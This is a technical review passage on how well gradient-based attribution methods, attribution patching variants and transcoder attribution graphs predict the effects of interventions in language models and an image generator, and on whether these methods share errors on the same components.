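In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with a version of RelP on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. This version also freezes attention weights, so it holds constant everything that attribution graphs hold constant. For each method, they kept the highest-scoring components, set all the others to their average activations and measured how much of the logit difference remained.

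RelP did better in almost every setting and used one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's behaviour. RelP was also the best attribution method in these tests on MIB, the circuit benchmark.

Subject–verb agreement is a favourable task for this method. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze attention, their trained directions lost much less of their effect on agreement than on tasks about negation or questions. Arora and colleagues also changed several rules at once, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of holding attention weights constant.

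You et al. came closer to isolating the effect of holding attention weights constant. They scored the words in movie reviews with BERT, an older text model, and compared the scores with the effects of masking one word at a time. They computed one set of scores with AttnLRP, a version of LRP that passes half the credit to the attention weights and on through the softmax. They computed the other with the rule that holds attention weights constant and passes all the credit to the values.

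On short reviews, constant weights raised the average correlation with the leave-one-out effects from 0.22 to 0.52. On longer reviews, the correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.26, possibly because long texts contain more words with overlapping information. Freezing attention in the middle and later layers helped most. But in a test that removed many words in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews.

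This is decent evidence that ignoring the softmax can be better than approximating it poorly. But it doesn't show that freezing attention is better than using the ordinary gradient, because AttnLRP differs from that gradient by halving products and using its own softmax rule. You et al. did not test the ordinary gradient. Their results also come from only one model, and they scored input words, not internal components.

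The choice of method can change most of a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared RelP with EAP-IG on six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The low agreement between the methods shows that at least one of them ranks many components badly, but it doesn't show which one.

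### GIM and the flattened softmax

Edin and colleagues object to freezing attention because it discards information that may be crucial. Their method, GIM, freezes normalization but keeps a modified gradient for attention. It makes three changes to the backward pass:

1. It divides the attention scores by 2, recomputes the softmax and uses the resulting flatter weights to calculate the gradient.
2. It holds normalization denominators constant.
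3. It halves the gradient where attention weights multiply values, where queries multiply keys, and in gated MLPs.

The flatter softmax addresses the problem of several positions carrying the same information. Suppose a head can copy a name from two positions with scores of 0, while a third position has a score of −4 and contributes nothing. The head's output is 0.99. The table shows how much the output falls when we lower one or both of the top scores by 20, and how much the gradients predict it will fall.

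| Patch | True fall | Ordinary gradient | Flattened softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score lowered by 20 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Both scores lowered by 20 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.19 |

The flattened softmax gives a much better estimate for the joint patch but a much worse one for the single patch. Edin and colleagues confirmed the improvement for joint patches in Llama-3.2 1B, where flattening brought the estimates closer to the effect of removing the two largest attention scores together.

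Even so, flattening the softmax contributes little to GIM's overall performance. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and scored input tokens in five models on six datasets. They then replaced the highest-scoring tokens one after another and measured the average fall in the output. Across all 30 pairs of model and dataset, this averaged 0.67 for the full method, 0.66 without the flattened softmax, 0.55 without frozen normalization and 0.36 without halving.

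This is the most direct evidence that freezing normalization helps, although the average for Qwen-2.5 3B improved from 0.69 to 0.77 without it. The large benefit of halving makes sense here because the test replaces whole tokens, a much larger change than most patches in attribution patching.

### Joint or single effects

Two evaluations of GIM appear to contradict each other. On MIB, Edin and colleagues report an average score of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching of edges. But Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM's error on the five most important heads was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. The one exception was Greater-Than in the same model, where GIM reduced the error from 44.1% to 41.4%.

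Zhang and Wang patch one head at a time and check whether the estimate matches the resulting change. MIB instead scores methods by CPR, the area under a curve of faithfulness (here, the share of the logit difference that remains) against circuit size. Measuring faithfulness means corrupting every edge outside the circuit at once, so a method needs to predict the effect of changing many edges together.

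Exact patching of single edges measures each edge's effect without error, but its CPR is well below GIM's in two of the three settings where results exist for both.

| Setting | Exact single-edge patching | Attribution patching | EAP-IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.21 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 |

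GIM does better than the exact values of single effects because its scores capture more about joint effects. A better estimate of single effects could not beat the exact values by this much. Zhang and Wang accept that GIM has a different target from theirs.

But the difference in targets may not explain all of GIM's errors on single heads. Zhang and Wang say they followed the public implementation, but they describe only a change to the softmax. If they left out frozen normalization and halving, their result doesn't apply to the full method. In another of their tests, on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM's error for attention heads was 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for attribution patching. Those figures cover heads in general, so GIM may help with typical heads but misjudge the most important ones.

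Accurate estimates of single-edge effects still help to find good circuits. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction, which targets these estimates, improved CPR over attribution patching in all six settings they tested. GIM's published score is higher than the correction's in five of these settings and equal to it in the sixth.

A high CPR also doesn't mean that a circuit reproduces the model closely. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1, and GIM's average is more than twice that. Scores above 1 come from leaving out edges that work against the right answer, which makes the logit difference larger than in the full model. On MIB's other score, which measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG. But that score doesn't account for the sign of each edge's effect, and it penalizes methods for finding edges with strong negative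 effects.

*Matryoshka attribution* identifies two more problems with CPR. The score has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can hide failures at others. It also gives most of the weight to large circuits, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25.

GIM no longer has the best results on MIB. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* learns its scores by training directly on joint interventions. At each step it picks a random circuit size, moves the activations outside the circuit toward their values on the contrast prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. As of September 2026, it led the official leaderboard with 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its large lead suggests that optimizing the joint effect directly works best on this benchmark.

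A researcher who wants a shortlist for activation patching should therefore use estimates of single effects. Estimates of joint effects are more useful for finding a circuit that keeps working when everything else changes, even if they are wrong about individual components.

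## How well attribution graphs predict interventions

An attribution graph implies predictions about the effects of interventions. If a strong path runs from feature A through feature B to the logit of a word, removing A should weaken B and lower the logit. Researchers test these predictions by changing features in the original model and measuring the downstream effects.

A prediction may fail because the attribution graph freezes attention patterns and normalization denominators. It may also fail because the transcoders are imperfect, the graph was pruned, or the influence scores ignore the sign of each edge. Only freezing is an error of linear approximation, since the other errors would remain even if attention patterns and denominators were constant.

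### Errors that don't come from freezing

The largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% on their 18-layer research model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error nodes add the missing output on the prompt under study, but they stay constant under an intervention. Suppose an MLP's output in some direction is 10, the transcoder's is 9, and the error node adds the missing 1. If an intervention lowers the MLP's output to 4 but the transcoder's only to 6, the local replacement model gives 6 + 1 = 7, which is 3 too high.

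Explanations also stop at error nodes, which have no incoming edges. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes instead of at the words of the prompt. With single-layer transcoders, the share was 63%. In a garbled request for malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

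Even an accurate transcoder may reach the right output by different steps from the original model. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer transcoder skips this reinforcement. If the reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder's graph gets the mechanism wrong even though its activations are right.

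Pruning removes real connections to make a graph readable. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still accounts for. For one acronym prompt, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes that remain at the default threshold, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The remaining edges keep their weights, so pruning leaves out some causes without distorting the others.

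Influence scores also lose the signs of edges because they use absolute values. Suppose feature S supplies all the input to features B and C, which send edges of +3 and −3 to a target. Removing S switches off both B and C, but the target's pre-activation stays the same. The influence scores count B and C as half of the target's input each, so S gets an influence of 1, the highest possible. The edge weights are correct here, and a signed sum over the two paths would give zero.

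### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

Ameisen and colleagues tested their influence scores on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, recorded how much the activations of later features changed, and compared these changes with the influence scores for the same pairs of features. The average Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.72. In a similar test on the model's output, influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than direct edges to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

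A correlation of 0.72 means that influence explains about half of the variation in the ranking of effects. This is good enough for choosing which features to study first, but not for forecasting what a particular intervention will do. Imperfect transcoders and missing signs also lower the correlation, so it is not a measurement of linear approximation error. Because influence has no sign, the comparison used the absolute size of each change. It therefore would not detect the error if a feature excited another in the graph but suppressed it in the model.

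Some of the agreement is almost automatic because of how the ablation works. To ablate a cross-layer feature, Ameisen and colleagues recompute the MLP outputs over a range of layers without that feature's contribution, hold them at these values, and let the later layers run. In this test, the range was the feature's own layer and the next two. A later feature that reads from the residual stream within this range receives almost exactly the change that its edge describes, because the MLP outputs in between are held fixed.

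The researchers acknowledge that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen. If A excites B and B excites C, ablating A weakens B almost by construction, so only the effect on C tests the graph. A correlation computed only over multi-step effects would be more informative and would probably be lower.

The perturbation experiments also hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't reveal effects that the graph misses because it fixes those patterns too, such as the role of the first "Aunt" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. In such cases, the ablation result would match the graph's prediction, but both would misrepresent the model's normal behaviour.

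The tests in the case studies are less strict. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a group of features at once, try several layers and use the layer with the largest effect. They often have to multiply activations by a negative number, because setting them to zero changes the output too little. In the acronym example, reversing a "say _A" feature hardly affected the answer until they multiplied its activation by −5.

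Such tests can confirm the outline of a mechanism without confirming its details. For 36 + 59, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size, but it had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91.

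### Comparing the two models layer by layer

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model directly, without pruning or influence scores. They perturbed it and the original 18-layer model in the same way at one token position, then compared the resulting changes in each later layer. Each perturbation changed an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector, or added a random direction. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

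These two figures together give some information about size. Let $v$ be the change in the original model and $u$ the change in the local replacement model. If $c$ is their cosine similarity and $r$ is the length of $u$ divided by the length of $v$, then

$$\frac{\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, the error is exactly 0.4. The results one layer later are therefore what we would expect if the predicted changes had about the right size and only their direction was off. (A ratio of 0.6 would give the same error, and both figures are averages, so this is only a rough check.)

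The agreement between the predicted and true changes gets worse over further layers, gradually in direction but sometimes drastically in size. If the cosine similarity stayed at 0.8 but the predicted change became twice as long as the true one, the error would rise to 1.8, compared with 1 for predicting no change. Single-layer transcoders had similar errors in direction. Their normalized error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but for the largest transcoders it grew slightly faster after that.

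Ameisen and colleagues froze attention patterns in both models, so this experiment can't measure the error that freezing them introduces. The original model still recomputed its normalization denominators, so the measured disagreement combines transcoder errors with the effect of frozen denominators. The disagreement would probably have been larger if the original model had also recomputed its attention patterns.

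The researchers note that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. One likely reason is that the case studies check only whether a few groups of features move in the expected direction, while the layer-by-layer comparison covers the model's whole internal state at a position. A graph can predict those directions correctly and still predict the size of an effect ten layers later poorly.

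### Ablations with attention free in an image generator

An experiment inside the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition, as Mazur and colleagues point out. They therefore tested their graphs by ablating features in the original image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], which processes the image and the text of the prompt in two separate streams. For each of 86 graphs, the procedure was:

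1. Select the 30 features with the most influence on other features.
2. Ablate one of them by subtracting its contribution from the MLP output at its own position.
3. Run the rest of the model normally and measure how the pre-activations of the other 29 change.
4. Repeat for every feature, which gives 870 pairs, and compare the absolute changes with the influence scores.

Attention, normalization and later MLPs all respond in this test, so its results include the error caused by freezing. The table shows the average correlations and what accounts for the target feature's pre-activation in the pruned graphs.

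| | Image targets (51) | Text targets (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error nodes | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Input embeddings | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Contributions too small to record | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Removed by pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Spearman correlation with ablation effects | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Pearson correlation with ablation effects | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Features account for much more of the pre-activation in graphs for text targets, but those graphs rank effects less accurately. A graph can therefore account for nearly all of a feature's activation on one prompt and predict the effects of interventions only moderately well. This can happen because the contributions add up correctly for any frozen attention pattern, even one that an intervention would change.

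Spearman correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The Pearson correlations are higher because the few pairs with very high influence dominate them, and the graphs predict those pairs well. Two pairs with lower influence and almost the same score could have effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

Tracing more of the graph helped only a little. On 30 targets, tripling the number of backward passes from 500 to 1,500 raised the Spearman correlation from 0.658 to 0.691 but also doubled the number of nodes left after pruning.

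Comparing these correlations with the 0.72 from the language model can't establish that freezing attention has little effect, because the two tests differ in the model, the type of transcoder and the choice of pairs. Any of these differences could hide a large drop in correlation caused by freezing attention. The targets also come from case studies, and testing only the 30 most influential features can't reveal an important feature that the graph ranks too low.

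Mazur and colleagues also checked predictions about the final image, using annotators who didn't know which intervention had produced it. The text stream's average share of attribution fell from 90% in the first of four generation steps to 5% in the last. Suppressing the text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them during the last two never did. This supports what the graphs show about timing, although earlier research had already found that image generators rely on the prompt mostly at the start.

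They also tested the negative edges of the feature that seems to suppress cat features on dog prompts.

- Reversing this feature alone on dog prompts never produced a cat in 36 images.
- Suppressing the dog features alone usually removed the dog, but produced a cat only once.
- Doing both, at lower strengths, produced a cat in 36% of images.

This is good evidence that the negative edges describe real suppression, which an unsigned influence score would not have shown. But the strengths differed between conditions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the suppressor's contribution.

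Graphs were less clearly better than a simple alternative for correcting a wrong colour, such as a stop sign that should be white but comes out red. Suppressing the "red" feature plus three features from its graph gave the requested colour in 82% of images. Choosing the three extra features by how often they are active together with "red" gave 77%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the features from the graph destroyed the object in 14% of images, compared with 22% for the alternative.

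### Tests on open language models

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) ran the closest test on an open language model in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They built graphs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from sparse autoencoders at four layers, in which each node represents a feature's activity over a whole turn of a conversation. To test an edge, they added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target's pre-activation. They tested the 40 strongest edges in each graph across 300 conversations and three types of autoencoder, for a total of 36,000 interventions.

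The sign of the edge matched the sign of the effect in nearly 100% of cases on average, and in at least 95% of cases for every graph. The tests of unsigned influence didn't check this. This test is also harder to pass than the test of direct edges in which the MLPs can't react, because the autoencoders are five layers apart and the signal has to pass through the model's own MLPs. Der and colleagues don't mention holding attention or normalization constant during the interventions, so both could probably vary.

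However, the strongest edges are the easiest to get right, and the result doesn't cover the many weak ones. A vector of length 1 is also probably small compared with the residual stream, so the test covers the range where a linear approximation should work best. Removing a feature or replacing its value can be a much larger change.

Edge sizes matched the measured effects less well, and the correlations fell as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues attribute this to higher-order effects that build up over longer texts. But the experiment's design would lower the correlations even in a perfectly linear model. An edge weight is proportional to the source feature's activation, while the intervention adds the same amount for every feature. If two features have equally strong connections to a target but activations of 4 and 1, their edge weights differ by a factor of four, but their measured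 effects are the same.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that an attribution graph measures how strongly one node influences another on a given input but doesn't contain the function that connects them, so it can't replace the model for calculating an output. An edge weight of 3 could describe a target that responds in proportion to its source or one that hardly changes until the source has fallen by half, and testing only one size of intervention can't distinguish the two.

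*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated a well-known intervention from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The original experiment suppressed features for a rhyme that the model had apparently planned and injected features for another word, at one token position at a time. The new study ran it at eight strengths on four open models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, using six public cross-layer transcoders. In all seven settings, the intervention worked at only one position, usually the last token of the prompt, where the measured effect rose by a factor of between 3.8 and 10 million. But the effect was large enough to count as a change in behaviour in only two settings. The weak results may be due to the small models or their transcoders, which had at most 2.5 million features where the paper gives a total, compared with 30 million for Haiku. They are therefore poor evidence about frozen attention,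 but they show that an intervention that succeeds on one model may not work on another.

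## Whether the methods err on the same components

Two methods make a joint error on a component when both of their residual errors are large and have the same sign. Suppose the true patching effect is $\Delta$ and the two estimates are $\hat\Delta_A$ and $\hat\Delta_B$. The residual errors are $e_A = \Delta - \hat\Delta_A$ and $e_B = \Delta - \hat\Delta_B$, so

$$\hat\Delta_A - \hat\Delta_B = e_B - e_A$$

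Subtracting one method's estimate from the other's cancels the true effect and any error they share, so the difference shows only the error they don't share. Suppose a component's true effect is 1. If the estimates are 0.2 and 1.8, a researcher can see that at least one is wrong. If both are 0.2, the researcher sees no disagreement and drops an important component.

### How much a second method adds

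Suppose each method misses 20% of the important components. If the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both methods miss a share of

$$0.2^2 + \rho \times 0.2 \times 0.8$$

The last column of the table assumes that 100 of 1,000 components are important and that unimportant components always score low.

| Correlation of misses | Missed by both | Chance that the second method misses what the first missed | Important components among those that both score low |
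|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 68% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 2.2% |

If one method gives a component a low score, there is still a 2.2% chance that the component is important. A low score from a second method cuts this chance by a factor of five if the two methods' misses are independent, but by less than a third if their misses have a correlation of 0.6.

Two methods' misses can be correlated even if the methods share no formula, because some components may be hard for any linear method. Suppose a quarter of the important components are hard, and each method misses 80% of these, independently of the other method, and none of the rest. Each method then misses 20% of the important components, and 16% are missed by both, which gives a correlation of 0.75 between their misses.

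Gradient attribution and attribution patching give the same estimate, apart from the sign convention, if they use the same replacement value, so their errors are identical. If one uses zero and the other uses a value from a contrast prompt, they still multiply by the same gradient when they start from the same input, so both scores vanish when that gradient does. It remains an open question how far their errors overlap with those of attribution graphs.

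As of December 2026, no published study seems to have correlated the residual errors of all three methods, or even those of one gradient method and attribution graphs, so the available evidence is indirect.

### Which nonlinear steps cause joint errors

The small worked examples for attention, thresholds and normalization give some idea of where the methods' errors might overlap. The table shows the signed residual errors of a gradient estimate and of an estimate that treats the step the way an attribution graph does.

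| Case | True change | Gradient error | Attribution graph error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated attention, weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12 | −2.87 | −0.82 | −0.87 |
| Moderate attention, weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 | −1.92 | +0.72 | −0.46 |
| Inactive feature switches on | +3.00 | +3.00 | +3.00 |
| Normalization, remove the 4 from (3, 4), first entry | +0.57 | +0.02 | +0.57 |
| Normalization, remove the 4 from (3, 4), second entry | −1.13 | −0.72 | 0.00 |
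| Normalization, add the 4 to (3, 0), first entry | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.57 |

Gradient methods and attribution graphs both err on saturated attention and inactive features, because the gradient is close to zero and the graph leaves out these components' response entirely. When attention weights are moderate, the two errors have opposite signs.

The methods differ most on normalization, but they still make the same error in the last row and can err in the same direction if the metric combines several entries of the vector.

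Transcoders probably reduce the overlap between the methods' errors, since their reconstruction errors affect attribution graphs but not gradients. Information shared between several positions can mislead a researcher just as badly, but the resulting mistake isn't a joint error under the definition above, because exact patching of one position misses the information too.

### The structure of attribution patching's errors

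*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) is the most detailed study of which components a linear method gets wrong, but it covers only attribution patching. Its method, Guided-AP, works because the errors follow patterns that a few exact measurements can reveal.

Errors can be concentrated in a few components. In the GPT-2 test where four components accounted for 80% of the error, the overlap with another method's errors would depend almost entirely on whether that method got the same four right.

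Errors on the same prompt also tend to share a sign. In 43% to 51% of the combinations of prompt and layer tested in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the layer's 14,336 neurons had errors of the same sign. This would almost never happen if the signs were random. The shared sign explains why Guided-AP can improve thousands of estimates by adding the same number to each.

Some of this shared error may come from rounding. Every exact effect on a prompt subtracts the same clean-run value, so a rounding error in that value shifts all the effects equally. Recomputing only the final readout in 64-bit precision reduced the benefit of the shift on indirect object identification (IOI) in Gemma from 17% to 10%. Refitting the shift to the more precise values raised the benefit to 16%. The best shift therefore depends partly on numerical precision, which curvature alone wouldn't explain.

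The third pattern matters most for joint errors. The estimates for the same components are wrong in the same way on many prompts of a task, so averaging over prompts doesn't remove the error. For example, if a head's error has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20 across prompts, averaging over 100 independent prompts shrinks the random part to 0.02 but leaves the mean error at 0.10.

To test for this, the researchers split 50 calibration prompts into two halves and compared the average errors of attention heads between them. They then used all 50 prompts to correct the averages on 100 new ones:

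1. Patch 1,600 combinations of head and calibration prompt exactly, starting with the heads that have the largest attribution patching scores on each prompt.
2. For each head measured at least once, take the mean of its residual errors.
3. Average the head's attribution patching scores over the new prompts and add this mean.

| Task | Correlation of errors between halves | Change in error, Qwen3-8B | Change in error, Qwen2.5-7B |
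|---|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | 0.80–0.81 | −75% | −79% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.57–0.62 | −19% | −25% |
| IOI | 0.69 | +5% | +52% |

On factual completion, the correction removed at least three quarters of the error without any exact measurements on the new prompts, and it changed the scores of only 13% to 18% of the heads. Most of the error in these averages must therefore be systematic and confined to a minority of heads. Using the calibration measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct the scores.

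The correction worked less well on the other tasks. The gains on subject–verb agreement were not statistically significant, and on IOI the correction made Qwen2.5's averages much worse. The researchers suspect selection bias, because they measured each head mostly on prompts where its score was large, and its errors on those prompts may not be typical. A correction helps a head only if it has the same sign as the head's average error and is less than twice as large.

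When each head's error was averaged over prompts, 90% to 98% of the total absolute error had the same sign, so the net error was 81% to 96% of that total.

This recurrence limits what agreement over many prompts can show. If attribution patching misses a head because the head is saturated on every prompt of a task, an attribution graph will probably miss the head's queries and keys on every prompt too. Agreement on a hundred prompts is then closer to one independent check than to a hundred. But the recurring errors could also come from later MLPs, which attribution graphs treat differently. The study didn't measure a second method's errors on each component, so its results can't distinguish between these two causes.

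### Evidence from other comparisons

The clearest examples of the methods failing together come from networks older than transformers. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) hand-set the weights of small LSTMs, which are networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a memory. Hao therefore knew how each network worked and which symbols an explanation should highlight.

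In a network that predicts which closing bracket comes next, three gradient-based methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients, gave every symbol a score of zero because one step in the network was heavily saturated. But layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the matching bracket.

Another network checks whether a string contains certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" somewhere before a "b". For the class that the network predicted, LRP, gradient times input and the plain gradient all gave a nonzero score only to the last letter. Hao then removed the highest-scoring letters one at a time until no pair remained. This meant removing 96% of the string on average for each method, the same as when removing letters at random, compared with 43% for the best possible order. Hao built these networks with extreme weights, so they show that the three methods can fail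 together, but not how often this happens in trained models.

Comparisons on language models mostly report the methods' scores, not their errors. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an average rank correlation of 0.36 between EAP-IG and RelP scores, which is also a rough upper limit on the correlation between their errors. If both methods' errors are the same size and unrelated to the true effects, the errors can't correlate more strongly than the scores do.

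Errors are probably related to the true effects, because a method that underestimates a component usually makes a larger absolute error when the effect is large. A correlation across all components can also be low even when both methods miss the same few important ones. The two methods' circuits also differ in composition, and EAP-IG's circuits were 94% and 98% MLP blocks in the two Gemma-2 models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, RelP was nearly accurate and attribution patching was almost uncorrelated with the true effects, so RelP and attribution patching can't share much of their error there.

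Averaging the methods gives another indirect test, because it reduces only the errors they don't share. If three methods are equally accurate and their errors correlate at $r$, the squared error of their average is $(1+2r)/3$ times that of a single method. This is 33% if the errors are independent and 73% if $r = 0.6$.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the edge scores of attribution patching and two versions of integrated gradients, and measured CPR on the MIB benchmark.

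| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Edge pruning alone | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

Edge pruning trains a mask that determines which edges to keep, so it optimizes the whole circuit directly. The overall averages suggest that the gradient methods share most of their errors and that a different kind of method helps, but the individual results support this less clearly. Averaging the three gradient methods improved both IOI results, but a large drop on multiple choice cancelled the gain. The edge pruning run also started from EAP-IG's scores, so it wasn't independent of them. Since CPR depends on joint effects, it can't show whether two methods misjudge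 the same single component.

Low agreement is common among explanation methods in general. *Order in the Court* (2021) found little agreement between methods, especially on transformers, and advised researchers not to judge a method by how well it agrees with others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that many reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different quantities. Its protocol for investigating disagreement starts by checking that the methods use the same output, units and baseline. Researchers would need to make the same checks before interpreting agreement.

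### A test of the overlap

A direct test would score the same set of components with each method and compare every score with exact patching:

1. Choose features from a transcoder, including some that are inactive on the prompt but active on the contrast prompt.
2. For each feature, fix one change in activation and use it for every method.
3. Make this change in the original model by adding the corresponding multiple of the feature's decoder vectors to the MLP outputs, and rerun everything downstream with nothing frozen.
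4. Estimate the same effect from the original model's gradient and from the unpruned attribution graph.
5. Subtract each estimate from the exact effect and keep the sign.
6. Among features with large true effects, compare how often the graph misses a feature overall with how often it misses one that the gradient also missed.

The key number, from the last step, is the share of important features missed by the gradient that the graph also misses. A miss could mean an estimate with the wrong sign or less than half the true size. If the graph misses 20% of the important features overall but 68% of those the gradient missed, agreement between the two methods adds little evidence.

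Graphs like those of Yang and colleagues have no nodes for inactive features, so the test should count a missing node as a score of zero. Otherwise it would leave out one of the two situations where the methods are most likely to err together.

Step 3 leaves attention free because a check that freezes it, like the one in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, shares the graph's assumption.

Using the same intervention for every method can matter as much as the choice of method. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested gradient estimates on a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 classes of connection, few enough to intervene on each one. The interventions replaced a connection's signal with its average on other stimuli. Attribution patching's rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.87 when it assumed the same replacement and 0.13 when it assumed the signal was replaced with zero.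 Two methods that both assumed zero would therefore appear to share large errors, even if their linear approximations were good.

The exact effects also have to be measured precisely, because both residual errors contain the same measured effect and any noise in it makes them look correlated. Dhawan ran every intervention three times and found that the sets of connections with the largest effects were stable, but did not rely on the order of effects near zero. Because errors recur across prompts, the test would also need many different tasks, and its uncertainty estimates shouldn't treat prompts as independent.

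The methods' errors are hard to compare, mainly because the methods usually score different units. Researchers apply attribution patching to attention heads, queries, keys and neurons, none of which has a node in a graph built from transcoder features. Published graphs also rank features by an unsigned influence score, so a comparison would require multiplying the signed weights along each path and summing the products.

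Transcoder features are the most natural common unit for comparing the methods, but a graph's error on a feature mixes the effects of freezing and of an imperfect transcoder. MLP neurons avoid this problem, and Arora and colleagues build attribution graphs from them. However, their method assigns credit through the neurons with relevance propagation, so the results might not apply to graphs with transcoders. Input tokens work for every method, but replacing a whole token is a much larger change than most patches.

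Researchers could run a simpler version now, without transcoders. They would compute the original model's gradient twice, once as usual and once with attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen, and compare both sets of estimates with exact patching of heads and neurons. The frozen gradient adds only one backward pass per prompt. This comparison would isolate the overlap due to attention and normalization. However, both estimates would linearize the MLPs in the same way, so it would probably overstate how often gradients and real attribution graphs err on the same components.
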